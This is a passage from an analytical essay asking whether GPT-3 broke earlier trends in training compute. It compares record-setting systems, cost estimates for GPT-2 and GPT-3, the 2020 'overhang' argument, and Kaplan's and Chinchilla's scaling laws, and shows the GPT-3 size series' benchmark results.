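The case that GPT-3 was late depends almost entirely on AlphaGo Zero. As recently as April 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You) listed AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master as the first systems above 10²³ FLOP. Both dated from 2017, and language models took more than two years to reach that level, first with Meena and then with GPT-3.

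Epoch AI's current list puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰. On these figures, GPT-3 used almost 480 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero instead of 1.5 times. The list includes no explanation for the change, but the definition of training probably changed. AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself, and playing those games took far more computation than adjusting the network's parameters afterwards. The new figures are roughly what one would expect if they count only the adjustments.

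Either way of counting can be sensible. Counting only the adjustments is closer to what the formula for GPT-3 measures, since OpenAI did not have to generate its training text. But DeepMind needed chips for the games too, so the higher figure is more informative about whether GPT-3 was a jump in resources spent. By that figure, DeepMind had already put about as much compute into a single system in 2017 as OpenAI later put into GPT-3.

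Even without the AlphaGo systems, GPT-3 was not far above everything else. These are the record holders on the current list, starting in 2016.

| Date | System | Developer and purpose | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | DeepMind, Go | 1.9 × 10²¹ | |
| September 2016 | GNMT | Google, translation | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 3.5 |
| May 2018 | ResNeXt-101 | Facebook, image recognition | 8.7 × 10²¹ | 1.3 |
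| September 2019 | Megatron-BERT | Nvidia, language | 2.2 × 10²² | 2.5 |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google, language | 3.3 × 10²² | 1.5 |
| October 2019 | AlphaStar | DeepMind, StarCraft II | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.3 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI, language | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 |

Meena is not included because its estimated training compute only equals AlphaStar's. The record hardly moved for three years after September 2016, and then four developers raised it 36-fold in a little over eight months. GPT-3 set the last of these records, but AlphaStar had exceeded the previous record by more.

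The burst looks less dramatic over a longer period. From GNMT to GPT-3, the record for training compute rose 47-fold in three years and eight months, or about 2.9-fold a year, well below the 6.9-fold rate for frontier models up to 2020. The GNMT figure is rough, however, because OpenAI's 2018 estimate includes a factor of about 30 to allow for the larger dataset behind Google's production system.

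### Flagship models as a separate trend

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, offered a way to reconcile the fast growth that OpenAI had found with Lyzhov's near standstill. They collected 123 milestone systems, several times as many as OpenAI or Lyzhov had, and proposed that there had been two trends since late 2015. The compute used for ordinary systems doubled about every six months. A small group of flagship projects at large companies, beginning with AlphaGo, started with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, but that amount doubled only about every ten months.

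On this account, "AI and Compute" mixed the two groups. A few systems trained with far more compute than the rest make the fitted line steeper if they come at the end of a series, and flatter if they come at the beginning, as AlphaGo Zero did in Lyzhov's comparison. Sevilla and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's result by limiting their data to the same period, from AlexNet to the end of 2017, when training compute across all their systems doubled every 3.7 months.

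GPT-3 was either far above the trend in training compute or close to it, depending on whether it is compared with ordinary systems or flagships. The trend for ordinary systems reaches about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in May 2020. GPT-3 used about 200 times that much, which put it almost four years ahead of the trend. The flagship trend reaches about 2 × 10²³ FLOP by the same date. GPT-3 used only one and a half times that much, which put it about half a year ahead. The flagship comparison seems fairer because OpenAI clearly meant GPT-3 as a flagship.

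However, the researchers first picked out the flagships by eye and only then looked for a statistical cutoff that would select the same systems. They settled on 0.76 standard deviations above the average log training compute of systems from about the same date. Looser cutoffs barely changed the doubling time. But the procedure grouped systems together because they used unusually large amounts of compute, so GPT-3's being typical of that group is weak evidence that it was typical overall. Sevilla and colleagues say they are not confident in the distinction between flagships and other systems.

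Sevilla and colleagues, who used the older, much higher figures, also fitted a line through record-setting systems from 2016 to 2022. The line accounted for 66% of the variation in compute with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included, and 93% without them.

### Testing for a break in 2020

If GPT-3 was a jump in inputs, a statistical test might find a break in the trend around its release. Epoch AI ran such tests in 2024 on 333 compute estimates for models from 2010 onward. It plotted the logarithm of compute against time and compared four curves:

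- a straight line, which means steady exponential growth;
- a line with a kink, where the growth rate changes on some date but the level doesn't jump;
- a broken line, where both the level and the growth rate can change;
- a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising.

More flexible curves always fit better, so the comparison needs a penalty for flexibility. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds such a penalty to the error of the fit, and a lower score is better. Differences below about 2 are usually considered negligible, while a difference above 10 is strong evidence. The researchers also repeated every fit on 1,000 resamples, artificial datasets made by drawing models at random from the real dataset. A result that appears in nearly all resamples doesn't depend on one or two models.

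The analysis of language models starts in June 2017, when Google published the transformer, and covers models that were among the ten largest when they came out.

| Curve | BIC | Share of resamples in which it beats a straight line | Date of break | Growth per year after the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 151.2 | | | 10.0-fold throughout |
| Kink | 136.3 | 98% | June 2020 | 5.0-fold |
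| Broken line | 135.7 | 98% | June 2020 | 6.7-fold |
| Hyperbola | 169.9 | 0% | | |

There is good evidence that something changed around the time of GPT-3, although the 90% interval for the date of the kink runs from April 2019 to December 2021. There is almost no evidence about what kind of change it was. The broken line beats the kink by 0.6 points, or odds of about 4 to 3, but the kink was slightly better at predicting data left out of the fit.

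The only change that appears in both curves is a slowdown. We would expect the opposite if GPT-3 had started a period of faster growth, but a slowdown is compatible with a single upward jump followed by slower growth.

Epoch AI does not give the size or direction of the jump in the broken line, but the direction can be inferred from the growth rates. After the break, the broken line rises 6.7-fold a year and the kinked line only 5.0-fold. The two curves differ only in that the second part of the kinked line has to start where the first part ended. Since this requirement makes the second part flatter, it must start higher than a line fitted to the later models alone. If both curves break on the same date, the jump is therefore downward, and the large language models that came out just after June 2020 were below the earlier trend in training compute.

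The individual models are consistent with this. GPT-3 appeared on May 28, 2020, so it probably belongs to the period before the break. In the following months Google published GShard, mT5 and Switch, which Epoch AI estimates took between 4.8 and 8.2 × 10²² FLOP to train, about a quarter of GPT-3's compute or less. The test seems to have detected the drop in compute after GPT-3 rather than a jump up to it.

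There was no clear break among notable language models in general. When the researchers included all of them instead of only the ten largest, a straight line with growth of 9.5-fold a year scored best. The kink scored better than the straight line in only 23% of resamples, and the broken line did so in 35%.

For the largest AI models of all kinds, the break in the trend came in 2018, well before GPT-3, and growth was slower afterwards. Both the kinked line and the broken line fit better than a straight line in every resample. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that developers had until then been running experiments that were small for the hardware available. On this explanation, they could increase training compute quickly by using more of that hardware, until training runs beyond about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters.

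The preferred version of this test excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI considers them atypical of modern machine learning because they were game-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards (3.3-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold), but the break stays in 2018. The exclusion is reasonable, but it removes the two systems that made GPT-3 look least exceptional on the figures used at the time.

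### Language models catch up

Epoch AI explains the different dates by catch-up growth. Language models began far below the compute frontier, meaning the largest training runs of any kind. Once researchers saw how useful language models were, developers could increase their compute very quickly, because other projects had already shown how to train at that scale. Language models reached the frontier around the middle of 2020, and after that their compute could grow only as fast as the frontier itself, at four- or fivefold a year.

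GPT-1's starting point fits this account. It used about 1/480th of the compute of the largest training run at the time, Facebook's image-recognition model. General-purpose models trained to predict text were behind, but language work as a whole was not, since GNMT, a translation model, had held the overall compute record two years earlier.

How much of the increase in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was catch-up with the frontier depends on the estimate used for AlphaGo Zero. On the older figures, AlphaGo Zero used about 110 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. Catch-up then accounts for over 90% of the full 163-fold increase, measured on a logarithmic scale. On the current figures, the frontier was only 4.6 times above GPT-2 in February 2019 and rose 36-fold by the time of GPT-3, so catch-up accounts for about 30%. Nvidia's Megatron-BERT had already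 reached the February 2019 frontier in September 2019, eight months before GPT-3.

The older figures are the better guide to how much compute a developer had been willing to use on one system, because they include the compute used to simulate the games. By those figures, OpenAI departed from the trend mainly in what it chose to train. A training run of GPT-3's size was not new for a leading AI company, but nobody before 2020 had used that much compute on a model that predicts text.

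## What the step cost and why it was taken then

Almost all of the increase in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came from spending. At rental prices, GPT-2's final training run cost about $43,000 and GPT-3's cost about $5 million, while a dollar bought only slightly more computation. Several companies could easily have paid $5 million. OpenAI did so first, after gaining access to a large enough computer and finding evidence in its own experiments that a larger model would be worth the money.

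Growth in training compute has three sources:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in peak computation per dollar × growth in utilization

Peak computation per dollar is the number of operations a dollar's worth of chip time could deliver at full speed. Utilization is the share of that speed the training run achieves.

### What GPT-3 cost

OpenAI has not published the cost of GPT-3. The best-known estimate, $4.6 million, comes from Li's article for the cloud company Lambda, *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*. Li assumed that a V100, the Nvidia chip that OpenAI used, performs 28 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip would need 355 years to train GPT-3, and Li priced that time at $1.50 an hour, the lowest rate he could find. He later called the calculation "extremely simplified" in TechTalks' *The GPT-3 economy*, since nobody could train GPT-3 on a single chip.

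GPT-3's electricity use suggests that the assumed speed was close to the real one. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) estimated that training used 1,287 megawatt-hours and that each V100 drew about 325 watts on average, including its share of the surrounding system's power. If cooling and other overhead added 10%, the run took about 3.6 million chip-hours. That implies an average of 24 trillion operations a second per chip and, at $1.50 per chip-hour, a cost of $5.4 million.

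A 2022 estimate is higher, at $12 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $33 million. It is GPT-3's training compute multiplied by the rental price per operation, adjusted for discounts and utilization. The interval is mostly a general allowance for error, because the researcher usually set such limits at about 0.4 and 2.7 times the central estimate.

The $5 million and $12 million estimates differ mainly in the price they assume per chip-hour. At 3.6 million chip-hours, a $12 million bill works out to $3.33 an hour. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) lists Google's price for a V100 as $2.48 an hour, which would make the bill $8.9 million. The price Microsoft charged OpenAI is unknown.

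Estimates well below $5 million either assume that the chips always run at full speed or measure something other than rent. Lohn and Musser calculated $1.65 million for Google's TPU v3 chips on that assumption, but considered $4.6 million more realistic. *Carbontracker* (2020) made a similar assumption for the fastest V100, at 130 trillion operations a second. It estimated about 28,000 chip-days, which would cost $1 million at Li's price.

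Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, instead estimated how much value the hardware lost while OpenAI was using it, assuming that chips lose about 28% of their value a year as better ones appear. By this method, the hardware cost of developing GPT-3 was $4 million, including experiments and failed runs. They assumed that development as a whole took between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, the final run accounts for roughly $1.8 million. Across the models they studied, estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high on average.

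| Basis of the estimate | Cost of GPT-3's final training run |
|---|---|
| V100s at full speed, $1.50 an hour | $1.0 million |
| TPU v3s at full speed, Google's list price | $1.65 million |
| Hardware's loss of value | about $1.8 million |
| Li's assumed speed, $1.50 an hour | $4.6 million |
| Speed implied by electricity use, $1.50 an hour | $5.4 million |
| Estimate from 2022 | $12 million ($5–33 million) |

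The $5.4 million figure is the most suitable for comparison with GPT-2, because the only cost estimate for GPT-2 also uses rental prices. Neither estimate includes salaries. Cottier and colleagues found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the full development cost of GPT-3 and three later models.

### How much of the increase was spending

Karpathy's figures for GPT-2, which Willison quotes, give a training cost of $43,000. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* cites a 2019 Reddit thread and a model card for these figures, not OpenAI's own accounts.

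These figures also set an upper limit on GPT-2's training compute. Lohn and Musser calculate that a TPU v3 unit needs 57 hours at full speed to complete one petaflop/s-day, a rate of 0.42 petaflop/s. Thirty-two units running for a week could therefore perform at most 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP would mean a plausible 23% utilization. The highest estimate, based on 100 passes through the data, would require 89% utilization, which is implausibly high.

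| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental cost | $43,000 | $5.4 million | 126-fold |
| Peak computation per dollar (FLOP) | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6-fold |
| Utilization | 23% | 19% | 0.8-fold |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 163-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, increased spending accounts for 95% of the growth in compute, or 92% using Li's figure of $4.6 million for GPT-3. If GPT-3 cost $12 million, spending grew 279-fold, faster than compute, because OpenAI would have paid more per operation than it did for GPT-2.

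The uncertainty about how many tokens GPT-2 processed matters less for cost than for compute. The rental bill depends on chip-hours, so a lower token count would reduce GPT-2's utilization but leave its cost unchanged. Even on the lowest token estimate, which implies that compute grew 1,250-fold, higher spending accounts for two thirds of the growth. The rest would come mostly from higher utilization, up from only 3% for GPT-2.

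Hardware was not improving fast enough to contribute much. Cottier and colleagues put growth in chip performance per dollar at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 1.5 over the 15 months between the two models. Lohn and Musser thought even that improvement had stopped, because the price of a standard-precision operation had not fallen since 2017.

The cost of training a notable system grew about 3.2-fold (0.5 orders of magnitude) a year between 2009 and 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), which covers 124 systems. At that rate, a 126-fold increase would take 4.2 years, so OpenAI reached this level of spending about three years sooner than the trend would predict from its previous model.

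The increase is much smaller when Google's Meena is the starting point. Patterson and colleagues report that training Meena took 232 megawatt-hours. The method used above for GPT-3 converts that to roughly 750,000 chip-hours, which would have cost $1.5 million at Google's list price. GPT-3 cost 3.6 times as much. That step would take 13 months on the 3.2-fold trend but took four, so GPT-3 was nine months early. This estimate is rough because Google used its own chips and did not pay list price.

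### The case for an overhang

An overhang is a stock of resources that people could have used earlier but did not. It matters here because it allows inputs to jump suddenly, since people only have to decide to spend and don't need to build new factories or wait for cheaper chips.

An essay posted online in July 2020 argued that AI was in an overhang and that GPT-3 would end it. Its author expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in compute and another $10 million in labor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment, very roughly $100 billion in total. A model 100 times as large might cost $1 billion, or 1% of that total. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, was already raising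 money in rounds of $2 billion. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, likewise wrote that GPT-3 was expensive for deep learning but cheap by the standards of science, business, government or the military.

The July essay also argued that compute could be much cheaper. Buying V100s at $10,000 each and using them for a year cost about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day at the speed the author assumed. A $1,000 gaming card could in principle deliver a petaflop/s-day for $25, which would have brought the cost of GPT-3 down to about $91,000. The author suspected that other bottlenecks prevented this, since otherwise somebody would have trained a GPT-3 much sooner.

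Several things could have stopped the expansion, and the essay went through them:

- OpenAI's scaling law was expected to fail at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute.
- A model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, though the author thought that the world's books alone contained more.
- The cost of attention rises with the square of the length of the text, which makes very long prompts expensive.
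- Connecting 500,000 chips is a very different problem from connecting 500.
- GPT-3 had used about $5 million worth of V100s, or 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centers, so several projects 100 times as large could exhaust the supply.
- Competition might drive profits toward zero, which would discourage investment.
- Running a model 1,000 times as large might cost $2 per page of text.

The author thought the networking problem might be serious and that chip production could not expand within months, but doubted that the commercial obstacles would hold anyone back for long.

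### What companies trained in the next two years

No company is known to have trained a model with close to 100 times GPT-3's compute by May 2022. DeepMind's Gopher, which finished training in December 2020, had 280 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens, so by the usual formula it took 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-3. Yuan 1.0, which the Chinese company Inspur announced in October 2021, took 4,095 petaflop/s-days, only 12% more than GPT-3. The largest was Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022. With 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, it took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times as much as GPT-3.

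Nine months after the July essay, its author admitted that it had been "shrill" and that reality had fallen well short of it. Convincing the people who controlled the budgets had been much harder than expected.

Companies did have the money, though, and spending rose a great deal once they decided to use it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware and energy cost of that run at $40 million, about 22 times the comparable figure for GPT-3, and the purchase price of the hardware at $800 million. The essay's billion-dollar project was therefore a plausible forecast of what a company would commit to AI hardware, but it was wrong by years about the cost of a single training run.

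The technical constraints in the essay do not explain this delay well. Training PaLM took about 29,000 petaflop/s-days, nearly three times the level at which the scaling law was supposed to fail, and PaLM was clearly better than GPT-3. Enough chips were available for an eightfold increase. Engineering was probably a more serious obstacle than the essay suggests, because few teams had experience training a model across thousands of chips. Meta, the first company to set out to replicate GPT-3 and succeed, took almost two years to publish its version, OPT-175B.

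It is therefore easier to show an overhang of money than an overhang of everything a training run needs. Google could have paid for GPT-3 many times over in 2019, but it would also have needed the software, a team and a reason to assign that team to the project.

### Why OpenAI went first

By early 2020 OpenAI had a reason to train a much larger model, and it had recently gained the means to do so. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company and agreed to build computing systems with it. GPT-3's final training run cost around half a percent of that sum.

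The computer mattered at least as much as the money. On the hardware that had trained GPT-2 in a week, GPT-3 would have taken about three years at the same utilization. Microsoft provided a cluster with 10,000 V100s, according to *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy that estimates GPT-3's emissions. Lohn and Musser call the cluster effectively one of the five largest supercomputers in the world. The whole cluster could have trained GPT-3 in about 15 days, but OpenAI used only part of it, so the run presumably took longer.

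Buying such a cluster would have cost far more than renting it for a few weeks. At the prices Cottier and colleagues use for V100s, servers and network equipment, each chip comes to about $24,000, and 10,000 of them to $240 million. GPT-3's training run was a $5 million investment, but it was possible only because Microsoft had made a much larger one in equipment, which OpenAI could keep using for other models.

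The evidence came from OpenAI's own experiments. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling law, which predicted how much the loss would fall as models grew. Kaplan was also an author of the GPT-3 paper, and its first author, Brown, had worked on the scaling law, so the people planning GPT-3 knew these results before outsiders did. They could estimate how well a 175-billion-parameter model would predict text, but not which tasks it could perform.

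Microsoft's money and the scaling results arrived within six months of each other, so OpenAI's case alone can't show which mattered more. Google is a useful comparison because it had money and chips throughout. It had used about a third as much compute on Meena as OpenAI used on GPT-3. A former Google engineer who had worked with its language models said that research labs like Google clearly had the resources for a GPT-3 earlier, but she was less sure that it would have been a priority. A reader of the July essay attributed the difference to the laboratories' beliefs. In his view, Google's main AI group favored work with short-term uses and DeepMind expected to assemble intelligence from many separately designed parts, while OpenAI's leaders thought that simple models would keep improving as they grew.

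That was an outsider's interpretation, but DeepMind's behavior partly supports it. Geoffrey Irving, who led work on Gopher, said that DeepMind had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". Gwern's *scaling hypothesis revisited* describes researchers elsewhere who went within two years from claiming they had expected GPT-3's results to dismissing them as mere engineering.

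### When spending follows expected returns

This history makes it harder to separate investment from returns as causes of GPT-3's success. Developers decide how much to spend partly by what they expect to get for it. If OpenAI spent more because it had learned that larger models would keep improving, then expected returns helped cause the jump in investment.

The example field from earlier shows how strong this effect can be. Every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, so at a budget of x units, one more unit adds about 4.34 ÷ x points. Suppose that developers aren't sure the curve continues beyond the current record of 100 units. They give a probability p that it does, and otherwise expect no further gain. A developer who cares only about the average outcome will keep adding compute until the expected value of one more unit equals its price:

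p × value of a point × 4.34 ÷ x = price of a unit

Solving for x gives a budget proportional to p. A developer who would buy 10,000 units if certain that the curve would continue would buy 200 if they gave it a 2% chance. New evidence that raised p from 2% to 100% would therefore raise spending 50-fold, with no change in the curve, the price or the value of a point.

In that case the developer has learned more about the returns, but the returns themselves have not changed. One can check this by asking whether the larger amount, spent earlier with the technique of the time, would have produced an equally good result. If so, the same returns were already available, and if the result would have been worse, the technique has since improved.

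By this test, the scaling results of January 2020 mainly changed what people knew. Google had published the transformer in 2017, the V100 had gone on sale around the same time, and GPT-3 used nearly the same architecture as GPT-2. A company that had spent $5 million on a GPT-2-style model in early 2019 would probably have gotten something close to GPT-3, if it could have solved the engineering problems. That condition is important because the technique includes software for splitting a model across many chips, as well as GPT-3's better training data and longer context window.

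The immediate cause of the increase in compute was higher spending, even if a discovery prompted that spending. A forecaster who extrapolated from earlier budgets would have missed the increase, because those budgets reflected earlier beliefs about what a larger model would do. A better forecast would have started from how much a company could afford and what would persuade it to spend that much.

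### What GPT-3 would have cost with a better allocation

OpenAI also had incomplete knowledge of the returns, so it built a much larger model than it needed. In March 2022, DeepMind published a new scaling law along with Chinchilla, a model designed to test it. The law implied that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text.

Applied to GPT-3, DeepMind's law predicts a loss of about 2.00. It attributes 0.06 of this to the model's limited size and 0.25 to the limited amount of text, so more text would have helped far more than more parameters. The cheapest way to reach the same loss is very different from what OpenAI did:

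| | GPT-3 | Cheapest model with the same predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 15 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.17 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 78 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.05 × 10²³ |
| Cost at GPT-3's price per operation | $5.4 million | $1.8 million |

Equal loss does not guarantee equal scores on every task, and the calculation depends on a formula that DeepMind fitted to other models and data. The Chinchilla model provides some support for the calculation, since it took about as much compute as Gopher and performed significantly better.

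The smaller model would have needed a third of GPT-3's compute and less than a tenth of its parameters. It would have been slightly smaller than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, so it would not have set a size record. Because another developer could have matched GPT-3's performance with a model of unremarkable size, GPT-3's parameter count makes the investment required look larger than it was. Google had already trained T5 on a trillion tokens, so training on enough text was feasible in 2020.

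The better balance between model size and training text changed the returns to compute, unlike the discovery that larger models keep improving. A developer who had spent more in 2020 but kept the usual balance would not have benefited from it. Once DeepMind had published the new balance, anyone could get more out of the same budget.

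## Did the returns to scale change?

The returns to scale hardly changed between GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI trained a series of models using GPT-3's method, and their loss fell with compute at almost the same rate that Kaplan and colleagues had measured on much smaller models. Returns had changed before GPT-2, when transformers replaced an older kind of network. They changed again in 2022, when DeepMind found a better way to divide compute between model size and training text.

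### The law OpenAI started from

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. This count leaves out the embeddings, which are the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers. The training text was an enlarged version of GPT-2's dataset, and most of the models had GPT-2's context window of 1,024 tokens. With the best model size for each budget, the loss followed a power law:

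loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050

Here C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, for a run that wastes none of it on oversized batches.

The exponent determines the returns to scale. Under the law, multiplying compute by k multiplies the loss by k^(−0.05), so doubling compute cuts the loss by 3.4%, and a hundredfold increase cuts it by about 21%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

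| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | |
| 100 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 0.43 |

The first reduction costs 99 petaflop/s-days and the second, which is smaller, costs 9,900.

For a transformer of a given size, the network's proportions had little effect on loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. But loss falls so slowly as compute increases that a 3% reduction takes an 80% increase in compute.

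With Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-2's training compute, the law predicts a loss of 2.28 for GPT-2 and 1.76 for GPT-3, a fall of about 22%. Estimates of GPT-2's compute vary widely, but this affects the predicted fall in loss less than it affected the estimated increase in compute. The lowest estimate gives a fall of 30%, and the highest gives 17%.

### Two meanings of "diminishing returns"

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their power laws imply diminishing returns. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* argues that their graphs make this easy to miss. A power law is a straight line on axes where each step is a factor of ten, so the loss seems to fall steadily toward very low levels.

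Yet in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern wrote that GPT-3's huge increase in size did not run into the diminishing returns that many people had expected. The two statements are compatible because they use the term differently. Returns do diminish in the economist's sense, since each additional petaflop/s-day improves the model less than the one before. Gwern's note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* uses the term for results that are worse than the known power laws predict. In a comment on Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* (2024), he added that AI developers had long ago measured diminishing returns in the economist's sense and used the power laws to forecast and design their models.

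Only the kind of jump Gwern describes would be a change in returns. A developer who moves along a flat curve gets less for each dollar, but the curve itself hasn't changed. Evidence that returns changed with GPT-3 would have to show that the model landed above or below the curve, or that the curve had a different slope.

### Where the law was expected to fail

Kaplan and colleagues expected their law to fail eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly and so the loss has to level off somewhere above zero. They also found that their results contradicted each other at large scales.

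The contradiction in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" came from its advice on using additional compute. For a hundredfold increase, it recommended a model about 29 times as large, trained on only three or four times as much text. Its other experiments showed that the amount of text limits how low the loss can go, and that this limit falls slowly as the text grows. With so little additional text, the limit would fall roughly as compute to the power −0.03, while the paper's scaling law predicted that the loss would fall as compute to the power −0.05. At some point the law would predict a lower loss than the text allowed.

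The two curves cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. The researchers thought the law would break down there or earlier, though they believed the numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They also conjectured that transformers might, at that point, have learned everything that can reliably be learned from text.

Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, over a third of that amount. The largest of Kaplan and colleagues' ordinary test runs had taken about 14, roughly 1/700 of the crossing point. OpenAI was extending the law into the range where its own researchers thought it might fail. If it had failed at the low end of their estimate, 1,000 petaflop/s-days, much of the money spent on training GPT-3 would have brought very little improvement.

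### Eight models with one recipe

Brown and colleagues trained eight models on the same mixture of data, with the same context window and number of training tokens. Apart from settings that developers normally adjust to a model's size, such as the learning rate, the models differed only in size and therefore in compute, so the series is an experiment on returns to scale with the technique held fixed.

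For their graph of loss against compute, the researchers added six tiny models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. A line through the best result at each level of compute has this formula:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

The exponent is almost the same as the earlier 0.050. A hundredfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 20% on the new trend line and 21% on the old one. Brown and colleagues extended the trend by two orders of magnitude and saw "only a slight (if any) departure" from it.

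"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" gives no figure for how far GPT-3's loss departs from the line. At GPT-3's compute the line predicts a loss of 1.73, and a loss 2% higher is what it predicts for two thirds as much compute. A gap that is barely visible on the graph could therefore mean that considerable compute was wasted. The graph does rule out a large change in the returns to scale in either direction, because GPT-3's loss is close to what the line predicts for its compute.

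Kaplan and colleagues had used GPT-2's kind of data and its shorter context window. The similar exponents suggest that GPT-3's new data and longer window did not make the loss fall faster with compute. These changes may still have improved models of every size by a similar amount. We can't tell by comparing the two lines, because some text is harder to predict than other text, so losses on different datasets are not directly comparable.

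GPT-2 and GPT-3 have one test text in common, the Penn Treebank. Their perplexities on it correspond to losses of 3.58 and 3.02 per word, a fall of 16%, which is a little less than the 22% the law predicts for text like the training data. A smaller percentage is expected because Kaplan and colleagues had found that unfamiliar text adds a roughly constant amount to the loss. Here too, GPT-3 did no better than its additional compute would suggest.

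Researchers still find similar curves. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the loss of next-token prediction models followed an approximate power law over the budgets it tested. This doesn't show that the law is universal, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats scaling laws as local descriptions whose slope can differ between ranges or setups.

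### Scores on tests

A lower loss is useful only if it makes the model better at something. Brown and colleagues averaged each of their eight models' scores across 42 benchmarks. The average rose steadily with model size when the prompt had only an instruction, and faster when it also had examples. They warn that the average is not a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself.

SuperGLUE, a standard set of eight language-understanding tasks, has the same pattern. These are the models' average scores on its development questions.

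| Parameters | Instruction only | One example | 32 examples per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 40.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| 350 million | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.2 |
| 760 million | 46.8 | 56.7 | 56.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 49.6 | 57.8 | 60.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 50.1 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 52.3 | 59.7 | 63.6 |
| 13 billion | 54.4 | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| 175 billion | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 |

The largest model has the highest score in every column, but the last step, from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, also covers the widest range of sizes. On this test, the score rose less per tenfold increase in size over that step than it did up to 13 billion parameters. The gain fell from 8.3 points to 5.6 with 32 examples, and from 6.8 points to 3.4 with only an instruction.

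The results of an experiment on fake news articles changed just as gradually with model size. Brown and colleagues asked about 80 people per model to tell short generated articles from real ones. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants were right 76% of the time for the smallest model, 62% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 55% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 52% for GPT-3.

Few-shot scores rise faster with model size than zero-shot scores because larger models gain more from examples. On SuperGLUE, 32 examples raised the smallest model's score by 9.6 points and the largest model's by 15. About six points of the gain at every size come from a single task on which all the models scored zero without examples, so the rest of the gain grew from roughly 3 points to 9. How much a developer gets from scale therefore depends on whether people give the model examples when they use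 it.

The few-shot line is steeper, but that doesn't mean it bends upward. It was already steeper among the models below 13 billion parameters, so this advantage did not first appear at GPT-3's size. The steeper slope also doesn't show whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes one it saw in training. Brown and colleagues leave that question open and suspect the answer varies by task.

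The faster rise makes it easy to overstate the effect of size when comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2. On Natural Questions, more than half of the gain from GPT-2's 4% to GPT-3's 29.9% came from the examples in GPT-3's prompt.

Arithmetic is the main exception to the gradual pattern. With examples in the prompt, the 6.7-billion-parameter model solved 12% of two-digit additions, the 13-billion-parameter model 56% and GPT-3 all of them. On three-digit additions, the 13-billion-parameter model solved less than 10% and GPT-3 solved 80%.

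### The limits of the experiment

The series has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so if the curve bent in that gap, the 175-billion result alone would not show where.

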